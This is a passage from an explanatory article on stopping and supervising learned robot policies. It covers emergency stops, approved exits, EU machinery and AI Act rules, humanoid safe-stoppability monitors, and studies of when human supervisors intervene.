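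An emergency stop button normally has to stop the whole machine. When an operator and a policy control different joints of a manipulator, a button that stops only the fingers that the policy controls is not an emergency stop for the arm. Designers may divide a machine into separate stopping zones if, for example, stopping everything would create new hazards, but each zone must be clear to the person at the button. The boundary between human and learned control on one manipulator is a poor choice for dividing zones because it is invisible and may shift during a task.

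A half-finished action can remain dangerous even if nothing falls. If an arm stops while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing, and if it stops while pressing a connector into a socket, the connector may jam. *Physical AI* notes that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue, and an emergency stop can do the same.

### An approved exit for each phase

In the trade article *Physical AI Safety* (*Automation World*, 2 November 2026), Gill-Lakhowal proposes that engineers decide in advance how a robot should leave each phase of its work if it loses its authorisation to act. Someone might cancel the job, for instance, or a supervisor might go off duty. The robot may be working properly and its next movement may be safe, but it no longer has permission to make it.

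Some factories already have parts of such a plan. PackML, a standard set of machine states for packaging lines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch production, describe how a process can hold, stop or abort. Many valves also move to a set position when they lose power. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check whether these measures cover everything the robot does.

A robot that pours from a bottle might have the following exits. The example is invented.

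| Phase when authorisation ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Reaching for the bottle | Stop and hold position |
| Closing the fingers | Open them and back away |
| Carrying the bottle | Put it down at the nearest approved place |
| Pouring | Turn the bottle upright, then put it down |
| Letting go | Finish opening the hand and back away |

Most of these exits require further motion, so they cannot replace the emergency stop. If somebody is standing where the robot is about to put the bottle, the emergency stop has to interrupt the exit as well. An exit also needs a time limit and a fallback, because the approved place may be full.

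A learned policy makes the plan harder to apply because it may not output which phase it is in. A separate program would have to infer the phase from gripper width, force and the tilt of the bottle. Letting the policy control the exit would be risky, since people may be withdrawing authorisation because they no longer trust it. A simple, fixed program for each exit would be easier to test.

To test the plan, Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing authorisation at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. Engineers should also record who approved the exit, what authority the robot had throughout the action and how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. For a policy that plans in chunks, this delay would reveal whether old actions remain in the queue.

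Random timing can find moments that the engineers overlooked, but it rarely hits short phases. Suppose a task takes ten seconds and the fingers spend 0.2 seconds in a position where opening them would tip the bottle over. Each random test has a 2% chance of hitting that moment. By the calculation used earlier for head shakes, a tester needs about 149 tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

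Even then, a single success would be weak evidence of reliability. A tester should therefore add deliberate interruptions during the short phases that look most dangerous, such as first contact and release.

### What EU law requires, and from when

As of December 2026, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still governs new industrial arms in the EU. It requires controls for both a normal stop and an emergency stop. Manufacturers do not have to follow ISO 10218. However, IBF Solutions reports that its 2025 versions became harmonised standards under the Directive on 7 September 2026, so authorities presume that a robot built to them meets the legal requirements they cover. CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of the part of ISO 10218 about the robot itself, lists which of its clauses correspond to the Directive's rules on stopping, starting and power failure.

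The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the Directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps the emergency stop and adds rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If software performs a safety function, the machine must also be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

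A safety controller can enforce the limits of a movement space by checking joint angles. Task limits are harder to enforce, because an arm can pick up the wrong bottle without leaving its permitted space. It is also debatable whether a policy that its maker freezes before sale still counts as self-evolving, while a robot that keeps learning at the customer's site fits that description much more clearly.

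The Regulation also requires an outside body to assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. If a policy moves the arm and a conventional circuit stops the arm, the policy does not trigger this requirement merely because it is learned. A learned gesture recogniser that served as the emergency stop could trigger it. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the stop separate from the learned parts.

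Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a direct rule on overriding a learned policy. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The Article does not define a safe state as one with the power cut, as Universal Robots does for faults in its own arms. For a robot holding a pan of hot oil, a safe state would also have to include a secure grip.

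This duty does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products, such as robot arms. A policy in such a product is high-risk only if product law requires an outside assessment and the policy is either a safety component or the product itself. Negotiators disagreed about whether machinery should come under the Act directly or only through the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers need to check the amended list of product laws before relying on the 2028 date.

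Many of the robots described earlier fall outside some of these rules. ISO 10218 excludes medical robots, prostheses, household products and service robots that the public can approach. It can apply to an arm in a laboratory, but EU machinery law exempts machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories. ISO 13850 does not apply to hand-held machines, or to machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A walking robot that falls over when it loses power comes close to the second exception.

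## A humanoid robot that cannot simply be switched off

Cutting the power to a walking humanoid robot makes it fall over. Locking its joints may not help, because a robot that freezes in mid-step can also topple. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, advises designers to assume that any locked pose is unstable. A stop signal therefore has to start a fallback controller, which keeps the motors powered and brings the robot to a safe posture.

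That controller has to keep working when other parts fail. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early safety system for the company's humanoid, Digit. The safety controller was outside the robot, and Digit could fall if the two lost communication. The company later put a safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which halts the robot under control before cutting the power.

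Even a working fallback controller fails from some positions. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens trained a neural network to predict when the controller would fail.

### The probability that a stop succeeds

Safe-stoppability is the probability that the fallback controller, triggered now, brings the robot to a safe posture without an accident on the way:

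V(x) = Pr(safe posture reached within T_max, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation | fallback starts in state x)

The state x describes the robot at one moment, and T_max is a time limit. The safe posture is standing upright with both feet on the ground and the arms in a default position. A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses. With α = 0.95, at least 95 out of 100 stops from that state must succeed.

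The probability depends on the fallback controller as well as the state. If a robot's hand is under a rail, a controller that lifts the arm will hit the rail, while one that keeps the arm still may succeed.

Sun and colleagues used a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints that stands a little over four feet (1.2 m) tall. A learned policy made it pick up an object from a conveyor cart, walk to another area and put the object down. The fallback controller was a second trained policy, which could reach the standing posture from many starting positions but had no information about the robot's surroundings. The paper does not state whether either policy was trained with RL, but the method works either way because it only needs to run the fallback and record the result.

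### Labelling states with simulated stops

To label a state, the program copies it into a simulator and starts the fallback controller. It labels the state safe if the robot reaches the standing posture without an accident, and unsafe if the robot falls or hits something. On a real robot, someone would have to return the machine to the same point in the same movement for each label, and the failed stops could wreck it.

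The researchers also recorded 40 runs on the real robot. An augmented-reality headset overlaid a virtual work area on the scene, so software could check for collisions without the robot hitting real equipment.

The network learns from one simulated stop per state. This can be enough to estimate a probability, because if nine out of ten very similar states are safe, the prediction that fits the group best is 0.9. But Sun and colleagues also weight the two labels differently in training to compensate for their unequal numbers. Suppose each unsafe example counts three times. The best prediction for the same group is then:

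0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75

The network's output can still rank states by danger, but a designer should not read it directly as the chance of a successful stop.

### Sampling near the boundary

Many states are easy to classify, so simulating stops from all of them wastes effort. The researchers' sampling method, PRISM, concentrates on states that the network gets wrong. It starts with three runs of the task and trains a first network. In each later round it adds three runs, measures the network's errors on a fixed set of labelled states, and uses the largest errors to define a difficult region. It then draws new states from a mixture:

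p_mix = (1 − β) × p_normal + β × p_difficult

Here β sets how much sampling effort goes to the difficult region. The program samples a run more often inside that region than outside it.

| Sampling method | Runs of the task | Simulated stops | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, first round | 3 | 715 | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| PRISM, final round | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
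| Uniform | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Uniform | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |

PRISM came close to the best uniform result with 42% fewer simulated stops. Its lead over uniform sampling at a similar number of stops is harder to interpret, because PRISM drew its states from 54 runs and the uniform method from only 30. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues tripled the number of stops by sampling more densely, but recognition of unsafe states rose only from 82.5% to 84.6%. New runs may therefore matter more than extra samples from old ones. A fairer test would spread about 7,300 uniform samples over all 54 runs.

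### Failures during picking and placing

About 28% of the uniformly sampled moments in simulation were unsafe, as were 35% of those from the real robot's runs, although the paper describes failed stops as rare. If an operator pressed the button at a random moment, this fallback controller would cause a fall or collision more than a quarter of the time.

Stopping the robot was most dangerous while it was picking up or placing the object, and carried little risk during steady walking. In a typical failure, the legs stood still but the upper body hit something as the fallback moved it towards the standing posture. Many failures therefore came more from the choice of fallback than from a loss of balance. Freezing the arms while the legs kept balancing could avoid some of these collisions, although it would leave the robot leaning over the conveyor.

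Sun and colleagues suggest adding a recovery policy that first moves the robot to a state from which it can stop. That could work for a hand inside a cart, but the robot would keep moving longer after someone pressed the button.

### The price of caution

A designer can make the network more cautious by changing its threshold. The researchers tested six settings on equal numbers of safe and unsafe states. The last two columns below apply the resulting percentages to 1,000 moments, 300 of them unsafe, which is roughly the proportion in the simulated task.

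| Threshold | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states accepted | Unsafe moments missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% | 2 | 266 |
| 0.49 | 98.44% | 78.56% | 5 | 150 |
| 0.51 | 96.46% | 88.32% | 11 | 82 |
| 0.53 | 94.05% | 93.58% | 18 | 45 |
| 0.55 | 89.14% | 96.82% | 33 | 22 |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% | 55 | 8 |

Going from 0.53 to 0.47 catches 16 more unsafe moments but also raises 221 more false alarms. That may be reasonable if an alarm only slows the robot down, but if every alarm stops the robot, it will rarely finish a task.

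By the paper's definition, a higher threshold α requires a higher chance of success, so the network should recognise more unsafe states and accept fewer safe ones. In this table, a higher threshold does the opposite. This is probably because the network's score measures danger, since positive scores mean unsafe states in a graph elsewhere in the paper. An engineer who raised the threshold from 0.47 to 0.57 to be more careful would miss about 30 times as many unsafe states.

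The scores also bunch together, with about 37% of the safe states falling between 0.47 and 0.57. Sun and colleagues report that simulated stops in this task had fairly predictable outcomes, so a well-calibrated network would score most of those states near one end of the scale. Because so many scores are close together, a small shift, for example after retraining, could greatly change the number of alarms.

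### A grippier floor and a real robot

Changing the simulated joints' damping or the motors' response hardly affected the results, but raising the floor's friction did. Recognition of unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7% because the feet could no longer slip slightly as the robot braked, so it tipped over their edges. Unsafe states also rose from 30.5% to 36.8% of the total, so the share of all states that were unsafe but missed rose from about 3% to 9%. A network trained for a smooth factory floor would need new tests before the robot walked on rubber matting.

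On five unseen runs of the real robot, the PRISM network recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. Uniform sampling from the same number of training runs gave 93.3% and 77.3%, but needed 6,820 simulated stops against PRISM's 4,099. These results do not show that PRISM separates safe from unsafe states better. Sun and colleagues present its lower acceptance of safe states as desirable caution, but moving the threshold can make any network more cautious.

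The labels for these runs also came from simulated stops, so the test shows that the network usually agrees with the simulator about positions a real robot reached. It does not measure how often the real robot would have stopped without falling. The states are also far from independent, because they come from only five runs.

### Stopping before a stop becomes unsafe

An operator might press the button at any moment, so ideally the robot would always stay in states from which it can stop. The network can keep checking the current state and start the fallback as soon as its predicted chance of success drops below α. With α = 0.95, if the chance falls from 0.99 to 0.96 and then 0.94 as the robot leans over a cart, the fallback starts at 0.94, when it will probably still work. If the chance drops from 0.97 to 0.30 between two checks, the fallback starts too late.

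Picking up the object takes the robot through states from which the fallback often fails. If the robot stopped before entering any of these states, it might never pick anything up. With a better fallback, there would be fewer such states. Until one exists, the designer could make the robot move slowly through them and keep people away.

Sun and colleagues leave automatic switching to future work. For now, the network alerts a human operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*. The alert is useful, but it puts the operator in a difficult position if a person is already in danger and the display shows that a stop would fail.

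The researchers also propose using the prediction to discourage a premature fallback. If software used the prediction to delay a stop that a person had requested, a false alarm could leave the robot moving towards someone. It would be safer to let the network choose between two responses that both begin immediately, such as standing up straight or keeping the arms still.

### Does 99% accuracy satisfy SIL 2?

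Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, the safety level that allows 0.1 to 1 dangerous failures per million hours. The 99% may come from a different scale in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. On that scale, SIL 2 allows a function needed no more than once a year to fail 0.1% to 1% of the times it is needed. But a network that checks a working robot all day is in constant use, so the hourly limit applies.

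The two measures differ greatly. Suppose the robot somehow avoids every state that the network classifies as unsafe. At the most cautious threshold, it accepts about 436 of the 1,000 moments in the earlier example, and about 2 of them are actually unsafe, or 0.43%. If an operator needs the emergency stop once every 1,000 hours, the rate of failed stops is:

1/1,000 × 0.0043 = 0.0000043 per hour

That is 4.3 per million hours, more than four times the upper limit for SIL 2. If people walking through a light curtain trigger a stop once an hour, the rate is 4,300 per million hours. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) similarly point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that any robot making 10,000 movements a day at 99% reliability makes 100 mistakes a day.

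Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the simulator is accurate and that the sensors, computer and fallback controller never fail. A SIL rating covers all of these parts, as well as their resistance to hardware faults and design errors.

Three of the Siemens researchers took a more cautious position five months later. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that the network can reduce the risk but does not provide the failure rate that certification requires.

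A better argument for measuring success rates is IEEE's point that failures per hour suit components that break at random, whereas a humanoid can fall with every part working because of its position and the floor beneath it. IEEE's report recommends measuring how often a behaviour succeeds under stated conditions, as engineers do for self-driving cars. Simulated stops could contribute to this evidence if tests on real robots confirmed the results.

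### Everything between the light curtain and the feet

Ding and colleagues built a conventional safety system around a G1 to find out which part they could not certify. A light curtain guards the open side of a 3 by 1.5 m work area. When someone crosses it, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio to software on the robot, which signals the balancing policy to halt.

Engineers can calculate the failure rate of such a system up to the point where the command leaves the safety controller. In a comparable Siemens emergency stop for an ordinary machine, the entire circuit, including the two switches that finally cut the power, has about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid has software and a balancing policy in place of those switches, and their failure rates are unknown. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because machinery standards assume that a machine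 without power is safe.

The balancing policy also accounts for most of the delay. Detecting a person and getting the command to the policy usually takes 65 to 120 milliseconds, and the robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a stop. A robot with one foot in the air generally has to put it down first, and braking too hard can cause a fall.

The researchers give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. That matches the normal radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds, but the system tolerates up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. Using the larger figure raises the total to about 1.27 seconds. For a person walking at 1,600 mm/s, the minimum distance is then:

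1,600 × 1.27 ≈ 2,030 mm

This is more than the width of the work area, even without allowing for the robot walking towards the person or someone reaching through the curtain.

The system did handle lost connections well. The researchers interrupted communication in four ways over 12 trials, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds each time. Twelve successes in 12 trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%.

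### A posture that needs no power

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's stop to a category 1 stop. But an emergency stop has to end with the power off, and the G1 needs power to stay standing. The robot would therefore have to finish in a posture that is stable without power, or someone would have to attach it to a support harness before switching it off.

Kneeling might provide such a posture. Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, is designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close*, Tangermann (2026) describes how it drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Kneeling permits a category 1 stop only if the robot stays up once its motors are off, but even if the robot falls, the fall is less dangerous from a kneeling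 position. Large humanoids now weigh close to 90 kg. If the centre of mass of such a robot drops 0.7 m, the fall releases about 620 joules, compared with about 265 joules for a 0.3 m drop from kneeling.

### Standards for robots that balance

No published international standard specifies how a balancing industrial robot should stop. Existing standards generally assume a base that is fixed or stable by itself. The usual rule that a stop must create no new hazards is also hard to apply to a robot that may have to step or swing an arm to stay upright. IEEE expects humanoid makers to be able to reduce the risk of falling but not eliminate it.

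ISO is developing a dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which was at the committee-draft stage in mid-2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication would come around mid-2028. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says the group wants to specify safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This would allow both standing and kneeling, but manufacturers would still need an accepted way to prove that either works.

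The draft covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. It would presumably cover a humanoid that normally walks by itself but sometimes accepts human control.

### Applying the method to a fixed arm

A fixed arm does not fall over when it loses power, but stopping it can still jam a connector or spill a pot of hot water. Engineers could therefore test an arm in the same way, by stopping it at many points in its task. They would have to change the definition of success, because Sun and colleagues count falls and collisions but not dropped objects. A successful stop might mean that the arm comes to rest, keeps hold of its load and does not press on anything with more than a set force.

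An engineer could use the simulator to test several fallback controllers from each moment. In an invented example, freezing succeeds in 60% of stops during the insertion of a connector, and backing away succeeds in 95%. For the pot, freezing succeeds in 99% of stops and opening the gripper always fails. The engineer could use such results to choose the approved exits that Gill-Lakhowal proposes for each phase of a task. The network would not have to run while the robot works, so its errors could not interfere with a stop.

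Simulated contact is a weak point, as the floor-friction result suggests. The force on a jammed connector depends on friction and stiffness, which simulators often get wrong. But engineers can check stopping behavior more easily on a fixed arm than on a humanoid, because they can stop the real arm hundreds of times with cheap connectors or a pot of cold water.

If designers want a network to monitor the arm during operation, they also have to train it on data recorded under human control. Sun and colleagues sampled only states that the robot reached under its own policy. An operator who takes over can move the arm into positions that the policy never visits, where the network's predictions may be wrong.

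## Whether a supervisor intervenes in time

A stop button works only if somebody notices the problem in time to press it, and people who supervise robots often have other work to do. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) studied this in *ThriftyDAgger* with ten people, each supervising three simulated robot arms. Each arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder, a form of peg insertion. The policy had learned from 30 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning.

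The researchers compared two designs. In the human-gated design, the person watches all three robots and decides when to take over. In the robot-gated design, the person plays a memory game, matching pairs of face-down cards, until a chime signals that a robot needs help. The person then switches screens, steers the robot and returns to the game once no robot is waiting.

### What triggers a takeover

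The human-gated design comes from *HG-DAgger*, an earlier training method. The robot's action is:

a = g × a_human + (1 − g) × a_policy

Here g is 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise, and only the person decides when it changes. One reason to leave this decision to the person is that when software switches control back and forth, the robot's controls can seem to lag, and people change how they steer.

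The robot-gated design of Hoque and colleagues, called ThriftyDAgger, requests help in state s if either of two conditions holds:

Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s) > β

The software measures novelty by how much the actions proposed by five networks vary, with each network trained on a different sample of the demonstrations. Risk is 1 minus a learned estimate of the probability that the policy will finish the task. When a ring is wedged against the cylinder, all five networks may propose similar actions, so novelty is low, but the situation may still be risky.

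The supervisor chooses a budget for how often the robot should request a takeover. In the tests the budget was 1%, and the software set the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of the states the policy had visited exceeded each one. Because exceeding either threshold triggers a request, the robot can request takeovers almost twice as often as the budget suggests. In a test with one robot, novelty triggered a takeover in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%.

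Control returns to the policy when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for states the policy has visited. As in Tang and Zhi's system, handback and takeover have different thresholds, and here the handback threshold is stricter.

The study also included two older robot-gated methods. SafeDAgger requests help when a classifier predicts that the policy's action would differ too much from a person's. LazyDAgger uses the same classifier but keeps the person in control for longer. The table gives averages per participant, summed over the three robots.

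| Method | Trigger | Tasks completed | Interventions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 5.1 | 10.6 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best methods, and participants found 58% more pairs. Participants considered HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more demanding and frustrating, apparently because watching three robots at once was hard and SafeDAgger interrupted often.

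These results do not show that people reacted in time. Whenever a robot was under human control, the simulator waited for a key press, so a participant who took five seconds to leave the card game lost no simulated time. In the human-gated condition, the robots kept moving until the person stepped in, so slow reactions used up simulated time, but those participants had no game to distract them.

When a supervisor who knew the task watched a single robot, all 83 training attempts succeeded with the human-gated design, compared with 76 of 86 with ThriftyDAgger. In a block-stacking task, the figures were 124 of 125 and 111 of 120. Some of ThriftyDAgger's failures may have come from running out of time rather than from a missed request for help. Still, the results suggest that an expert who can give one robot full attention is better than the robot at deciding when the human should intervene,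 and that this advantage can disappear when a person has to watch several robots.

### Too late with a working button

Suppose a robot hand is about to knock over a glass, and the failure becomes visible 0.6 seconds before contact. The person needs 0.4 seconds to notice it and press the button, and the stop path needs 0.3 seconds to bring the hand to rest:

0.6 − (0.4 + 0.3) = −0.1 seconds

The stop comes 0.1 seconds late even if the button works. These figures are invented, and the person's reaction time is probably too short. If the person took two seconds to react, the stop would come 1.7 seconds late.

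Cutting the stop path to 0.15 seconds would leave an average of 0.05 seconds to spare, but reaction times vary. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the person would still be late about 31% of the time. Slowing the robot helps more, as it does with stopping distance. If the failure becomes visible at the same distance from the glass, halving the speed gives the person and the stop path 1.2 seconds in total. That leaves at least 0.5 seconds to spare, though a gesture recogniser would use up some of it.

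The calculation also assumes that the supervisor is looking at the right robot. If a supervisor watches three robots in turn for one second each, an average of 0.67 seconds passes before they look at the one that is failing, which is more than the 0.6 seconds available. With twelve robots, the average is about five seconds.

### Why people step in late

Recent studies of learned manipulators reveal more about why people intervene late than about how many seconds they take. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people as they supervised a simulated arm learning by RL, over 24 training runs. The quality of the robot's latest action hardly distinguished the moments when people took over from the moments when they did not. People tended to step in after progress had stalled. The researchers therefore model the probability of an intervention as:

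α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

V estimates how promising the situation is, δ is the smallest acceptable improvement, and α is the higher of the two probabilities. Simulated supervisors that followed this rule ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did.

A supervisor who waits for the robot to stall will notice a gripper that keeps fumbling with a handle. But a robot can swing its elbow into a glass without stalling on its way to a bottle. The participants also had less reason to intervene quickly than the supervisor of a real robot, because nothing in the simulator could break.

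Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, use a different model, in which a person steps in when recent errors add up to more than a threshold:

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_w > α

Each c is the cost of one recent action. If every action costs 0.1 and the robot acts ten times a second, a person with a threshold of 1 steps in after about one second, and a person with a threshold of 2 after about two. The researchers raised the threshold as the policy improved because they assumed that people watch a reliable robot less closely.

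Experts sometimes failed to react in time or waited to see whether the agent would recover, and some took control too late to prevent a crash. These observations come from simulations of driving and a humanoid and include no counts, so they don't show how often such delays would happen with a robot arm.

Fatigue could lengthen the delays. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) lists tiredness and network delay among the reasons human monitoring fails, but its experiments concern driving and locomotion. The four conditions in the ThriftyDAgger study lasted about 44 minutes in total, so they provide little evidence about delays at the end of an eight-hour shift.

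### Measuring late and needless interventions

Two studies of mobile robots used methods that would also suit manipulators. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), every participant watched the same recording of a robot exploring a tunnel until they intervened, so their intervention times are directly comparable. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a test that replayed each of 40 robot states once with human help and once without. If the robot does just as well alone, the intervention was unnecessary.

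A study of manipulators could show many people the same recordings of failing grasps and measure how long each person takes to intervene after the first frame in which the error is visible. It should include successful grasps to count needless interventions, and it should keep failures rare, because participants who expect a failure every minute will watch more closely than someone whose robot fails once a day.

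The person's first movements after a takeover also give a clue. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, treat a takeover as late if the person begins by undoing the robot's last movement, and as early if the policy would have done roughly what the person does. Their software then adjusts the threshold γ for requesting help:

γ_new = γ × e^(−βy)

Here y is 1 after a late takeover, −1 after an early one and 0 otherwise, and β sets how much the threshold changes. With β = 0.1, a late takeover lowers the threshold by about 10%, so the robot requests help sooner next time.

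Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well software predicts interventions. In a real-robot study in *MILE* (2025), people intervened at a rate of around 30% to 40%. A program that always predicted "no intervention" would therefore be right more than half the time while missing every intervention.

### How many robots one person can supervise

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives a simple estimate of how busy one person would be with N robots:

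busy share = N × T_help / T_run

In a test-tube task, one robot needed 42 seconds of a person's help (T_help) in 1,365 seconds of running time (T_run), so ten robots would keep the person busy 31% of the time. For a task with a disk, ten robots would keep the person busy 8.5% of the time. Both percentages are estimates from tests with one robot at a time.

A supervisor who is free 69% of the time can still be unavailable when a robot needs help. If the ten test-tube robots need help independently of one another, then when one needs help, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of the other nine does too. A common cause, such as a change in the lighting, could make all ten need help at once.

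The reliability of the policy matters as much as the number of robots. With ThriftyDAgger, participants spent 58% of the session steering, although they had only three robots. How many robots one person can handle also depends on what that person has to do. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), one operator looks after three robot stations, but spends about ten seconds per attempt resetting the scene and scoring the result rather than preventing accidents.

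Larger fleets can also slow the computers down. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) describes parcel-handling robots that use a policy on a shared server. A single robot received a response in about 50 milliseconds, but with 16 robots on one of the tested systems, the median was 505 milliseconds. This is the policy's delay, not a person's, but if the same server also decided when to request help, a request could take up most of the 0.6 seconds in the earlier example before it reached anyone.

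A delay in the operator's connection affects the correction as well as the takeover. In the twelve-robot system of Zhai and colleagues, a small learned model assists the remote operator when commands arrive late or get lost. This may keep the robot moving smoothly, but it also puts a learned model back in control just after a person has taken over from one. Success rates alone can understate the effect of such delays. In *CARE* (2026), which studies robots that transport objects under human guidance, delays of up to two seconds in the operator's response affected final success less than they affected how often the robot stalled or lost track of the operator.

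Some developers try to reduce the need for human corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that start with a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections, then improve it by learning from their own successful attempts. People only reset the scene and label each attempt as a success or failure. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. But if each of the 96 robots made one attempt a minute, a 98.3% success rate would mean about 1.6 failures a minute across the fleet. A single supervisor could not be relied on to catch any failures that could hurt someone.

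### When a robot misjudges its own risk

When a robot decides when to ask for help, the supervisor depends on the learned system's estimate of its own risk. In the ThriftyDAgger study, the participants were playing cards, so they probably would not have noticed a problem that the robot failed to detect. Liu and colleagues let the human operator decide when to intervene, to ensure that tasks succeeded and that people could trust the system.

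Some evidence supports this objection. Xue and colleagues show a simulated car heading towards danger while an uncertainty-based trigger gives a low probability of asking for help. They explain that uncertainty can fall after a system has visited a dangerous area a few times, even though the area is still dangerous. A second trigger, trained to imitate people's interventions, asked for help when the car was safe, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards. This is a single example from driving, but five networks trained on similar demonstrations could also all predict the same bad grasp.

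*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) reports error counts for an automatic monitor on simulated manipulators. The monitor responds to blur, fog and other visual disturbances by adapting the policy instead of calling a person. With one policy, it failed to react in 246 of 1,000 disturbed attempts and raised a false alarm in 12.5% of undisturbed ones. With another policy, it failed to react in only one disturbed attempt but raised a false alarm in 26.5% of undisturbed ones.

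Even the lower false alarm rate would be a burden if disturbances were rare. If they affected one attempt in 20, more than three-quarters of the first monitor's alarms would be false, and a supervisor might start to ignore them.

*ASkDAgger* adjusts the threshold to meet a chosen target, such as a minimum sensitivity, which is the share of necessary requests that the robot makes. To measure sensitivity, someone has to find the cases in which the robot should have made a request but did not. The method of Zhao and colleagues changes its threshold only after a completed takeover, so these cases never affect it.

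A system can let both the human and the robot trigger an intervention, as Zhai and colleagues' system does with a floor operator and a predictive model. Suppose a person misses 20% of failures and a model misses 25%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 5% of failures.

The model of Zhai and colleagues probably does not miss failures independently of a human operator. It learns from the moments when the floor operator forced a takeover, so it may learn to react as late as the operator does, and it gets no positive examples of the failures the operator missed. Fog on a camera could also hide a failure from both the model and a remote operator.

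The person may also watch less carefully because the model is there. If their miss rate rises from 20% to 60%, the two triggers together miss 15%, which is still better than the 20% an attentive person misses alone. If it rises above 80%, the combination is worse than an attentive person alone. A supervisor who plays cards until a chime sounds probably has a miss rate close to 100%, so that arrangement relies almost entirely on the model's trigger.

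A designer can make the second trigger more useful by recording every human takeover the robot did not request and lowering the threshold after each one. The person's interventions then correct the errors the robot cannot detect.

The robot should also pause when it asks for help, instead of continuing until someone answers. If the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to detect the failing hand once it becomes visible, the pause takes effect after 0.4 seconds, 0.2 seconds before contact. The person's reaction time then affects only how long the robot waits. This works when the robot can safely hold still. If it is pouring hot water, the monitor has to start an approved exit instead, and the person needs a stop control that works even when the monitor detects nothing wrong.
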